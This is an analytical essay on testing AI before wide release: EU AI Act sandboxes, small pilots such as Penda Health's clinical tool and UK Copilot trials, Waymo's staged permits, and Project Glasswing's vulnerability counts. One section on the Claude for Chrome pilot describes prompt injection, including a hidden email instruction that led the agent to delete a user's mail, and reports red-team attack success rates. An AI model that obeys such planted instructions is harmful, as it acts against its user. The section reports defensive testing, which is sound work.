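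Article 60 lets companies run real-world tests without joining a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. In some countries, the test may start if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. It can last six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. In the Omnibus, the European Union extended this route beyond the high-risk uses listed in the Act to products such as medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, so the triage company would also have to follow the rules for clinical studies of devices.

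Patients who arrive at an emergency department unconscious cannot consent to taking part in a test, but a test that leaves them out misses many of the cases in which triage matters most. The Act's consent rule covers tests outside a sandbox. Inside one, the authority and the company agree on safeguards, and the authority would probably still want consent wherever patients can give it. Medical device law allows researchers to seek consent afterwards in some emergency studies.

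None of these articles lets an authority waive a requirement, so the text supports Ahern, not Buscemi and colleagues, on whether sandboxes can relax the rules. Article 57 only requires authorities to use their existing discretion in a way that supports innovation. If a law calls for proportionate treatment of small companies, for example, the authority can be generous in deciding what is proportionate.

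### The new deadlines and the EU-level sandbox

The AI Act originally required each member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. The main duties for high-risk AI begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

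These dates could leave some companies very little time. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to process an application, the maker of a recruitment tool would enter on 2 November 2027, a month before its duties begin. The triage company might have until August 2028, but its software falls into both groups, so preparing for the earlier date would be safer.

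The transitional rules also give companies a reason to skip the sandbox. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company may therefore gain more by making one lawful sale before the duties begin than by spending a year in a sandbox. The exemption is less useful to companies that redesign their products often, as many AI companies do.

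The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, the Office would have done so from 2028, according to a Council of the EU document, and the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeated that date in January. The final law sets no start date and lets the Office decide whether to open a sandbox.

This sandbox would accept only systems that the AI Office supervises. Most are products built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed it. The others are very large online platforms and search engines, or AI systems that form part of them. Small and mid-sized companies would have priority, but few develop general-purpose models or run platforms of that size. The triage company could not apply, because it rents its model from someone else and its product is a medical device.

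### Spain's pilot

Spain opened its AI sandbox more than two years before the new deadline. The country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, houses the sandbox, and the national regulators for data protection and for medicines and medical devices also take part. Applications closed on 30 January 2025, and testing began on 3 April. Ahern reports that 44 projects applied and 12 were accepted. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score.

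All 12 were high-risk systems, and officials chose them partly for variety. They included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, software that compares applications with job requirements, and an early warning system for crowd incidents. Two were similar to the triage example. One transcribes emergency communications, and the other monitors patients by telephone.

Spain planned from the start to publish technical guides from the sandbox, and in December 2025 it issued guidelines based on the pilot. A company's exit report can stay confidential, so without such guidelines the other 32 applicants, and companies that never applied, would learn little from the tests. Because Spain also promised to keep participants' business secrets confidential permanently, the guidelines can share general lessons but not everything the authorities saw.

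The pilot is weak evidence of how sandboxes will work once the law fully applies. The Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force, so participants were practising compliance and had little need for protection from fines. Exit reports also could not speed up conformity assessments, because none were yet taking place under those rules.

### Capacity, coordination and appeal

Ahern studied the Act and the public plans of member states as they stood in June 2025. Spain was the only country with a working sandbox. Five others were actively preparing one, four had announced concrete intentions to set one up, and 16 had published no detailed plans. These counts exclude Greece. Most of the countries that had made progress had already run a sandbox for financial technology.

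Ahern's first concern is capacity. To supervise the triage test, an authority needs people who understand language models, medical devices, data protection and discrimination law. Financial sandboxes already take a lot of staff time, even though they cover only one sector. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, depending on the country. They base this on work with industry partners rather than a survey, and they are developing a tool to make up for the missing expertise. Still, their claim is plausible, since few regulators had reason to hire AI testers before the Act.

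National sandboxes may also interpret the same law differently. One might accept the triage company's test results while another asks for a larger study, and companies would then apply wherever approval looked easiest. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raised the same worry in April and noted that the Commission had not yet adopted common rules. The Commission has since adopted them in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which should reduce differences in who gets in and how the process runs. But two authorities following the same procedures could still read the same test results differently. An authority's advice could also conflict with the technical standards that European bodies are still writing for the Act.

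Finally, Ahern doubts that companies will want to take part. A company in the sandbox gets no general waiver, and it leaves without a presumption of conformity, which would oblige authorities to treat its product as compliant unless they had evidence otherwise. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards do get this presumption, once the standards exist. A participant may also have to show its algorithms to officials who deal with its competitors, and those officials may discover that the product is far from compliant. Large companies can pay for lawyers and private testing instead. Small ones can ask the AI Office's service desk for help, and under the Omnibus they can use simpler documentation whether or not they join a sandbox.

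One good reason to withhold the presumption is that a few months in one hospital may not show that triage software is safe everywhere. Another is that companies could present their time in the sandbox as a sign of approval, which critics of financial sandboxes call "riskwashing". As a compromise, Luxembourg plans to have its sandbox give an assurance of compliance and leave certification to the notified bodies.

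Demand for Spain's sandbox suggests that Ahern may be too pessimistic. The sandbox attracted almost four applicants per place in little more than a month, without offering waivers or a presumption of conformity. Some of that interest may have come from the novelty of an early pilot. But the delay to the standards also makes sandboxes more attractive for now, because companies cannot yet use the main alternative.

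### Sandboxes that can waive rules

Britain's financial regulator could waive some of its own rules for companies in its sandbox, and several newer AI schemes take a similar approach. Under a 2024 law, a state office in Utah can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that reduce a company's penalties or give it time to correct a breach. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences that state law would otherwise require. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies request waivers from US federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The following month, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in which companies would test products under temporarily modified rules.

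A scheme can waive only the rules its operator controls. Utah or Texas might give the triage company relief from state law, but the company would still have to satisfy federal law on medical devices, so a federal scheme could help it more. Buscemi and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan provides for sandboxes under individual agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator already runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the regulator recently published the outcome of the second phase and announced further AI sandboxes, including one for tools that predict how medicines behave in the body.

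The EU accepts waivers in other fields. It has considered a sandbox for new medicines in which developers would work under temporary, adapted rules. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that on 4 December 2026 member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds, which can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

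Ahern offers a reason to treat AI differently from a field such as energy, where regulators may suspend old rules while they work out new ones. The EU has already written the new rules for AI, and companies mainly need help applying them. This is a reasonable defence of the AI Act's own requirements, but it is less convincing for the triage company, which also has to comply with data protection and medical device laws that predate modern language models. The sandbox offers little relief from those laws beyond possible protection from fines.

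A waiver can also remove protections for people outside the company. If a regulator let the triage software assign priorities without a nurse's review, the company would learn more about how well the software works alone, but patients would be the ones harmed by its mistakes. The EU's approach gives companies less room to experiment but keeps more of the patients' legal protections in place.

### Sandboxes and general-purpose models

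The authority can supervise the triage test because everyone knows what the software is for, so the plan can specify who will use it, which errors matter most and when to stop. Such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which may draft letters, write code and answer questions about chest pain. Six months of testing in one hospital reveals little about the model's other uses. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that each use needs its own test environment, because the risks, measurements and acceptable error rates differ. Some of the worst dangers, such as use of the model in cyberattacks, come from people who would never apply to join a sandbox.

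The EU AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, the products people use, rather than the models inside them. Even the AI Office's sandbox would test products built on general-purpose models.

The best argument for using sandboxes anyway is that much of the harm from a general-purpose model depends on where people use it. A laboratory test can measure how often the model misjudges a written case, but it cannot show whether tired nurses stop checking its suggestions on night shifts. No developer can study every workplace, but 27 national authorities could each study a few and share what they learn. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety law that is also a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and is less stable as a result. The AI Office could make particularly good use of sandbox tests because it oversees both general-purpose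 models and many of the products their developers build on them.

This argument is strong for products but does not extend to the model as a whole. A successful triage test is no evidence that the same model will refuse to help an attacker, and developers' safeguards and vetting are better suited to that problem. Even for the product, the test result may become outdated. If the developer replaces the model a month later, the exit report describes software that the hospital no longer uses.

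The triage company can partly protect itself by contract. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The company could ask for advance notice of changes, or for continued access to the version it tested, but a business with 30 employees has little bargaining power. Its position would be even weaker if it had adapted a finished AI system instead of renting a model, because the original provider of such a system can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

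## Pilots with small groups of users

An organisation can usually run a pilot without a regulator's supervision or special access from a developer. For example, a ministry can buy 1,000 licences for a commercial AI assistant, give them to some of its staff and observe the results. The organisation must meet its legal duties, including any EU rules on real-world testing, but otherwise it has to contain the risks itself, mainly by keeping the trial small.

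### What each limit protects and what it hides

Suppose a city housing office wants an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests. For the pilot, the office gives the agent to 20 of its 400 caseworkers, all in one of its eight branches. The agent may read requests and draft replies but may not book contractors. A caseworker approves every reply. The office will end the pilot if the agent twice treats a gas leak as non-urgent.

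With only 20 users, a fault can reach few tenants. But a pilot that small is likely to miss rare errors, as well as problems that appear only when many people use a system at once. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had the second kind of problem in 2025 when it gave an AI tool to half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that simultaneous requests slowed the tool so much that its advice no longer arrived in time. Testing before the launch had not revealed the problem, and a pilot with five clinicians would probably have missed it too.

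Keeping the pilot in one branch lets managers watch it closely while the other seven carry on as before. But that branch may have newer buildings or a better manager than the others. Clinical error rates differed noticeably between Penda's clinics, even though the same company ran them all and they served the same city.

The limit on actions gives the strongest protection, since the agent cannot send a contractor to the wrong address if it cannot book one. But the limit also prevents the office from learning how well the agent handles bookings, which may be the task where it hoped to save the most work.

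Because a caseworker approves every reply, the pilot measures the caseworker and the agent together. A caseworker who reads ten drafts a day carefully may start approving them unread when there are 200. If the office later drops the approval step, it will be running the agent in a way it has never tested. It could partly prepare by running the agent in "shadow mode", as in the stage of the hospital triage test when nurses could not see the software's ratings. The office could then compare the agent's decisions with those of its staff, but it would not learn how staff react to the agent's advice.

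A stopping rule is useful because managers agree to it before they have a reason to keep going, but a strict rule can end a pilot too soon. Two missed gas leaks are serious, but the office would need to know how many its caseworkers miss without the agent. A fixed end date can also affect the results. The UK's Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), suggests that some staff may have held back from using the tool because they knew they would lose it.

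### A browser agent with 1,000 users

In 2025 Anthropic began piloting a Chrome extension that lets its model Claude click buttons, fill in forms and manage email in the browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one test, Claude read an email with instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and deleted the user's emails without checking.

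Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a pilot limited to 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan, admitted from a waiting list. Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services. Users could also choose an experimental autonomous mode, which kept safeguards only for highly sensitive actions.

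The pilot's best-known figures came from Anthropic's own testers, not from these users. The testers attacked the extension in autonomous mode, using 123 test cases that covered 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people cannot see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

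Anthropic therefore compared the same product with and without safeguards, under deliberate attack. It did not randomly assign users to different versions, and the rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter an attack. Most users should have been safer than the figures suggest, because by default Claude asked for confirmation before risky actions.

The software developer Simon Willison nevertheless called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. This is a strong objection to autonomous mode, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only a few successes. It is a weaker objection to the pilot, which Anthropic kept small because the extension was not yet safe enough for general release.

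In November 2025 Anthropic launched a version of the extension with improved safeguards, and in 2026 it opened the extension to every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test now succeeds against three newer models, even without extra safeguards. The company replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers. Without additional safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. With all safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

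Real use did contribute to this progress, because Anthropic trains its models on attacks that include some it found by monitoring live activity. It does not say how many came from the pilot. The released product also has a classifier that, by default, checks each action and approves those it judges safe, so users no longer have to. Anthropic added this safeguard after the pilot began, and its published evidence for the safeguard comes from testers' attacks.

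### An AI safety net in Nairobi clinics

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to catch their mistakes. The tool reads the notes as the clinician completes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to look at a red alert before they continue, but they can then ignore it.

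From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over about 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each came from. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, with roughly one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits.

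Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between enthusiasts and everyone else. But the physicians were judging written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so part of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. The tool also seemed to lengthen visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

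The results for the first month were much weaker. Diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was significant. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda responded by appointing a staff "champion" at each clinic, tracking how each clinician dealt with alerts, coaching clinicians individually and praising those who did well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%. That share stayed at around 40% in the other group, where the tool ran in shadow mode. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but Penda had also made the tool faster in the meantime.

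A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in shadow mode, during which the tool raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the AI group also died, early in the pilot, when the software did not yet display red alerts reliably. Korom and colleagues write that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had used the tool correctly. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

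Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Time that the findings had changed the standard of care the company expected. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger trial that tested whether patients benefited. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

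Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may have had no benefit. Experts rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly. These results support the pilot's finding about the quality of clinicians' recorded decisions, but they don't establish that patients benefit.

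One possible reason is that the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. Penda also had an unusually strong quality programme, which left less room for improvement. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or it might struggle to get staff to use it at all.

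### Copilot in the UK civil service

The Government Digital Service gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The assistant works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts text and summarises meetings. The Government Digital Service found that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. It based this figure on 7,115 replies from users, who chose from ranges of time saved. It took the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

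The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff, then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week in November. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 of these diaries. The evaluators counted time as lost if a person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment turned a saving of 1.5 hours for generating an image into a loss of half an hour, but drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

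The department found no robust evidence that these savings made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. The evaluators also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Average saving in the diaries, after adjustment | Observed time, with and without Copilot (min:sec) | Accuracy score, with and without Copilot |
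|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours (research summaries) | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

With so few participants, one slow reader could explain much of the gap in summarising reports. The Excel result is still a useful warning, because diary writers believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people observed took longer with it and made more mistakes.

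The estimated saving of 26 minutes does not strictly contradict the lack of evidence on productivity. Some staff told the department's interviewers that they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the employee, but it does not add to the department's output. A minister who multiplies 26 minutes by the number of civil servants is assuming that the estimates are accurate and that all the saved time goes into useful work.

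A third evaluation included a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate more reliable, but it still depends on self-reports. The licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department took no measurements before the trial. If the users were already faster workers in ways the survey did not capture, the estimate wrongly attributes that speed to Copilot.

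In April 2025 the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot. The evaluation did not cover this version, which cannot search the department's own data. Officials at Business and Trade were still working out whether the paid version was worth its cost when they published their findings in August.

### Why a successful pilot may not carry over

Volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic than colleagues who join later. The Department for Business and Trade had also picked some users at random, so it could check for this, and it found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups. However, the randomly chosen staff held about 30% of the licences and returned only 18% of the diaries. People who disliked Copilot or never opened it may not have replied. Selection may matter more for the browser agent, because users who are comfortable with an agent may also be quicker to notice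 when it does something odd. Their safety record could therefore be better than the general public's.

Users in pilots also get more help than ordinary users do. The Government Digital Service found that getting staff to use Copilot took substantial effort, and at Penda, managers and champions encouraged clinicians week after week. An organisation that expands from 1,000 users to 50,000 has to pay for 50 times as much coaching or expect weaker results. A comparison of costs and benefits should include the coaching as well as the licence fee.

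Novelty can inflate early usage, so a short pilot may exaggerate the value of a tool that people enjoy trying. At Business and Trade, half the licence holders used Copilot on the busiest day, 8 October, but the average for working days over the whole pilot was 30%. Most kept using it, though, with 68% using it at least once a week at the October peak and 67% in late November. A short pilot may also understate the value of a tool that takes practice. Penda's staff got better at using AI Consult, and a pilot that ended after its first month would have found almost no effect on diagnosis or treatment.

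Sponsors usually want good news. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company helped pay for the Penda study, advised on the tool's development and took part in the analysis. The Government Digital Service ran its trial as part of a government drive to adopt AI. This doesn't make the results false, and the Penda study openly reports a weak first month and no clear benefit to patients. Sponsors may have more influence over which findings people hear about. Microsoft promoted the 26 minutes saved each day as nearly two weeks a year for each person, alongside praise from the technology secretary. It also cited work coaches at the Department for Work and Pensions who used Copilot to personalise advice for jobseekers. But that department's trial gave no licences to Jobcentre staff, so any work coaches with Copilot may have been using the free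 version.

Academic institutions have similar incentives. A research centre that employs several of the later Penda trial's researchers announced the results under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The headline is accurate, but it omits patient outcomes, which were the trial's main question. The announcement later mentions that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

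Finally, as with the triage software, the model may change after the test. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better, which is plausible, but their trial did not test them.

### Widening permission by stages

An organisation can deal with some of these problems by treating each expansion as another test and keeping the power to reverse it. In California, for example, a state regulator holds that power over driverless taxis. In March 2024 the regulator allowed Waymo to drive on highways in parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reported that the company had no immediate plans to carry passengers on them. Waymo was testing on the state's freeways by August 2024 and began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. At first it offered these trips only to some riders, according to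 CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*.

The cars had trouble with roadworks. Waymo stopped freeway trips in May 2026 because of concerns about construction sites and resumed them in late July, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

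The California DMV withdrew permission only for freeways, where it saw the danger. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the taxis could continue on city streets. This was possible because permission had been granted in stages, but the earlier stages had not removed the fault. Waymo had tested on freeways for more than a year before carrying passengers there, and its own pause did not prevent the incidents in November.

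The office and browser pilots had no comparable outside check. Anthropic decides when its extension is safe enough, and a ministry decides whether to keep Copilot. Failures in these pilots are also harder to see. Highway patrol officers were present at one of the Waymo incidents, and video of it spread online, whereas a wrong figure in a briefing may go unnoticed for months. A ministry that wants to be able to reverse its decision therefore has to keep checking samples of Copilot's output after the pilot ends.

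## What early use reveals and what it misses

Since May 2026 Anthropic has published running totals from Project Glasswing, so outsiders can see some of what a developer learns from restricted access. Some of the totals come from partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview mainly on their own software and told Anthropic how many flaws they found. The rest come from Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the same model, and these counts are much more detailed.

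### From 23,019 findings to 75 patches

By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the model had produced 23,019 findings in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. These numbers were the model's own estimates, and people had not yet checked most of the findings.

Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, then reproduced individual findings and reassessed their severity. They had so far assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings (28%). Of those, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The rest were 165 false alarms and 493 real flaws that were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is reasonable if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, but too high if the firms began with the most alarming cases.

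Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical bugs. Some of these fall outside the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for findings before they were checked. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unvetted bugs, and the model rated 175 of them high or critical, so up to a third of the 530 may have had no human assessment. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed bugs of similar severity. It looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report before it discloses a confirmed bug, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

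Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 bugs, or 14%. Anthropic attributed this partly to timing, because most of the bugs were still early in the disclosure window. By convention, a researcher tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Maintainers can release a patch on the first day of this window, so it explains only why they didn't have to hurry.

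Anthropic also thought it was undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It acknowledged that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. It gave the average time to patch a serious bug as two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a 14% patch rate. The average presumably covers only bugs that already have patches, which leaves out the slowest cases.

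Later figures show that timing can no longer be the main explanation for the unpatched bugs. Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs of all severities by 22 May, according to Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for these scans listed 629 known patches in total. Even if all of them were for bugs reported by May, about 60% of those bugs would still have no known patch, long after their 90 days had run out. Some of these may have been duplicates or been fixed silently.

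### What the later totals count

Commentators often set Glasswing's large totals beside its small ones, although they count different things.

| Figure | Date or period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | To 22 May | High or critical flaws that about 50 partners found |
| At least 129,000 | April to July | Verified flaws of all severities, from a survey that covered only some partners |
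| 5,500 | April to October | Verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans |
| 37,966 | To 2 November | Candidate flaws from the open-source scans, most of them unchecked |
| 5,087 | To 2 November | Findings reported to open-source maintainers |
| 629 | To 2 November | Reported open-source flaws with a known patch |
| 217 | To 2 November | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings |

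The thirteenfold increase in the partners' total between May and October overstates the growth, because the May figure covers only serious flaws and about 150 organisations joined in June. The 33,000 flaws rated high or critical by October are a closer comparison for the May figure, although they also include some from Anthropic's own scans.

The October total is also much less certain than its size suggests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says that it rests on 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If each report came from one partner, the survey covered about a sixth of the partners. For the total to be five times higher, the others would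 need to have found nearly as many flaws each, but partners that found few may have been less likely to respond.

The count of 217 comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares it with the 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure". But maintainers never received most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. The count also leaves out any flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

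Even for open-source code, the ledger's count of 217 fixes is probably too low, since the dashboard shows 629 patches on the same date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) suspected careless record-keeping behind a similar gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. The breakdown of the November ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) suggests a simpler reason. The ledger lists 4,866 findings as reported and 217 as fixed, which together almost equal the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so about 400 patched flaws are probably still listed as only reported. This would also explain why Garrity found only 15 new fixes in two months, while the dashboard total rose by 208.

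Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. Garrity also misreads these, taking their rise from 2 to 1,670 between September and November as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, so it had reported the same bug more than once to people who were short of time. Better evidence for Garrity's concern is that maintainers had patched 18 findings before Anthropic told them. If other researchers can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

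He also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities he attributes to Anthropic, which he thinks undermines the company's warnings about danger. But Glasswing was meant to repair flaws before anyone exploited them, so either a successful programme or an exaggerated threat would produce a low number.

### Real bugs and real vulnerabilities

By November, the outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had a different experience with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November the service sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely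 wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

Much of the disagreement stems from different definitions. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine problem, which is close to the firms' rate, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the affected code is normally unreachable. It warns that the rate of valid findings is only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

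The curl batch is also an unusually weak set of findings. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, whereas its outside firms concentrate on serious flaws, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Still, the model seems to overrate severity in general. Garrity found that, among flaws with ratings from both the model and the maintainer in the ledger in September, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers rate only some flaws, so these may not be typical, but the outside firms' 62.4% in May also suggests that the model overrates severity.

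An inflated rating wastes a maintainer's time. Stenberg complains that the reports were far too long, and only a few of the suggested patches were almost ready to use. Two weeks later, the team had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs. The Atlantic Council describes a wider problem, with maintainers having to sort through a large number of reports from Anthropic and other researchers. By November, 3,225 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them. Skipping this step gets findings to maintainers sooner, but they must then do the checking that had been slowing Anthropic down.

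### Checking data that Anthropic withholds

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that he found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he suspected "something fishy about the data". He thought it was a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it.

On 22 May, before he wrote, Anthropic said it was not publishing the partners' findings in full because attackers could exploit a flaw before users had installed the update. It promised much more detail once patches were widely in use.

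This is a good reason not to disclose where a flaw is or how to exploit it, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many flaws partners had repaired, how long the repairs took, or how many findings were false alarms. Anthropic could also say how many of the same flaws an older model would have found. That would help to settle another of Schneier's complaints, that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. As one of his readers pointed out, he cannot know this without the missing data either.

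The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models examined different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the problem of trust. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full write-up. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but changing even one word of the text would produce a different hash. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the write-up and anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches the published one, Anthropic had that exact text when it listed the hash and did not change anything afterwards, such as the severity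 rating.

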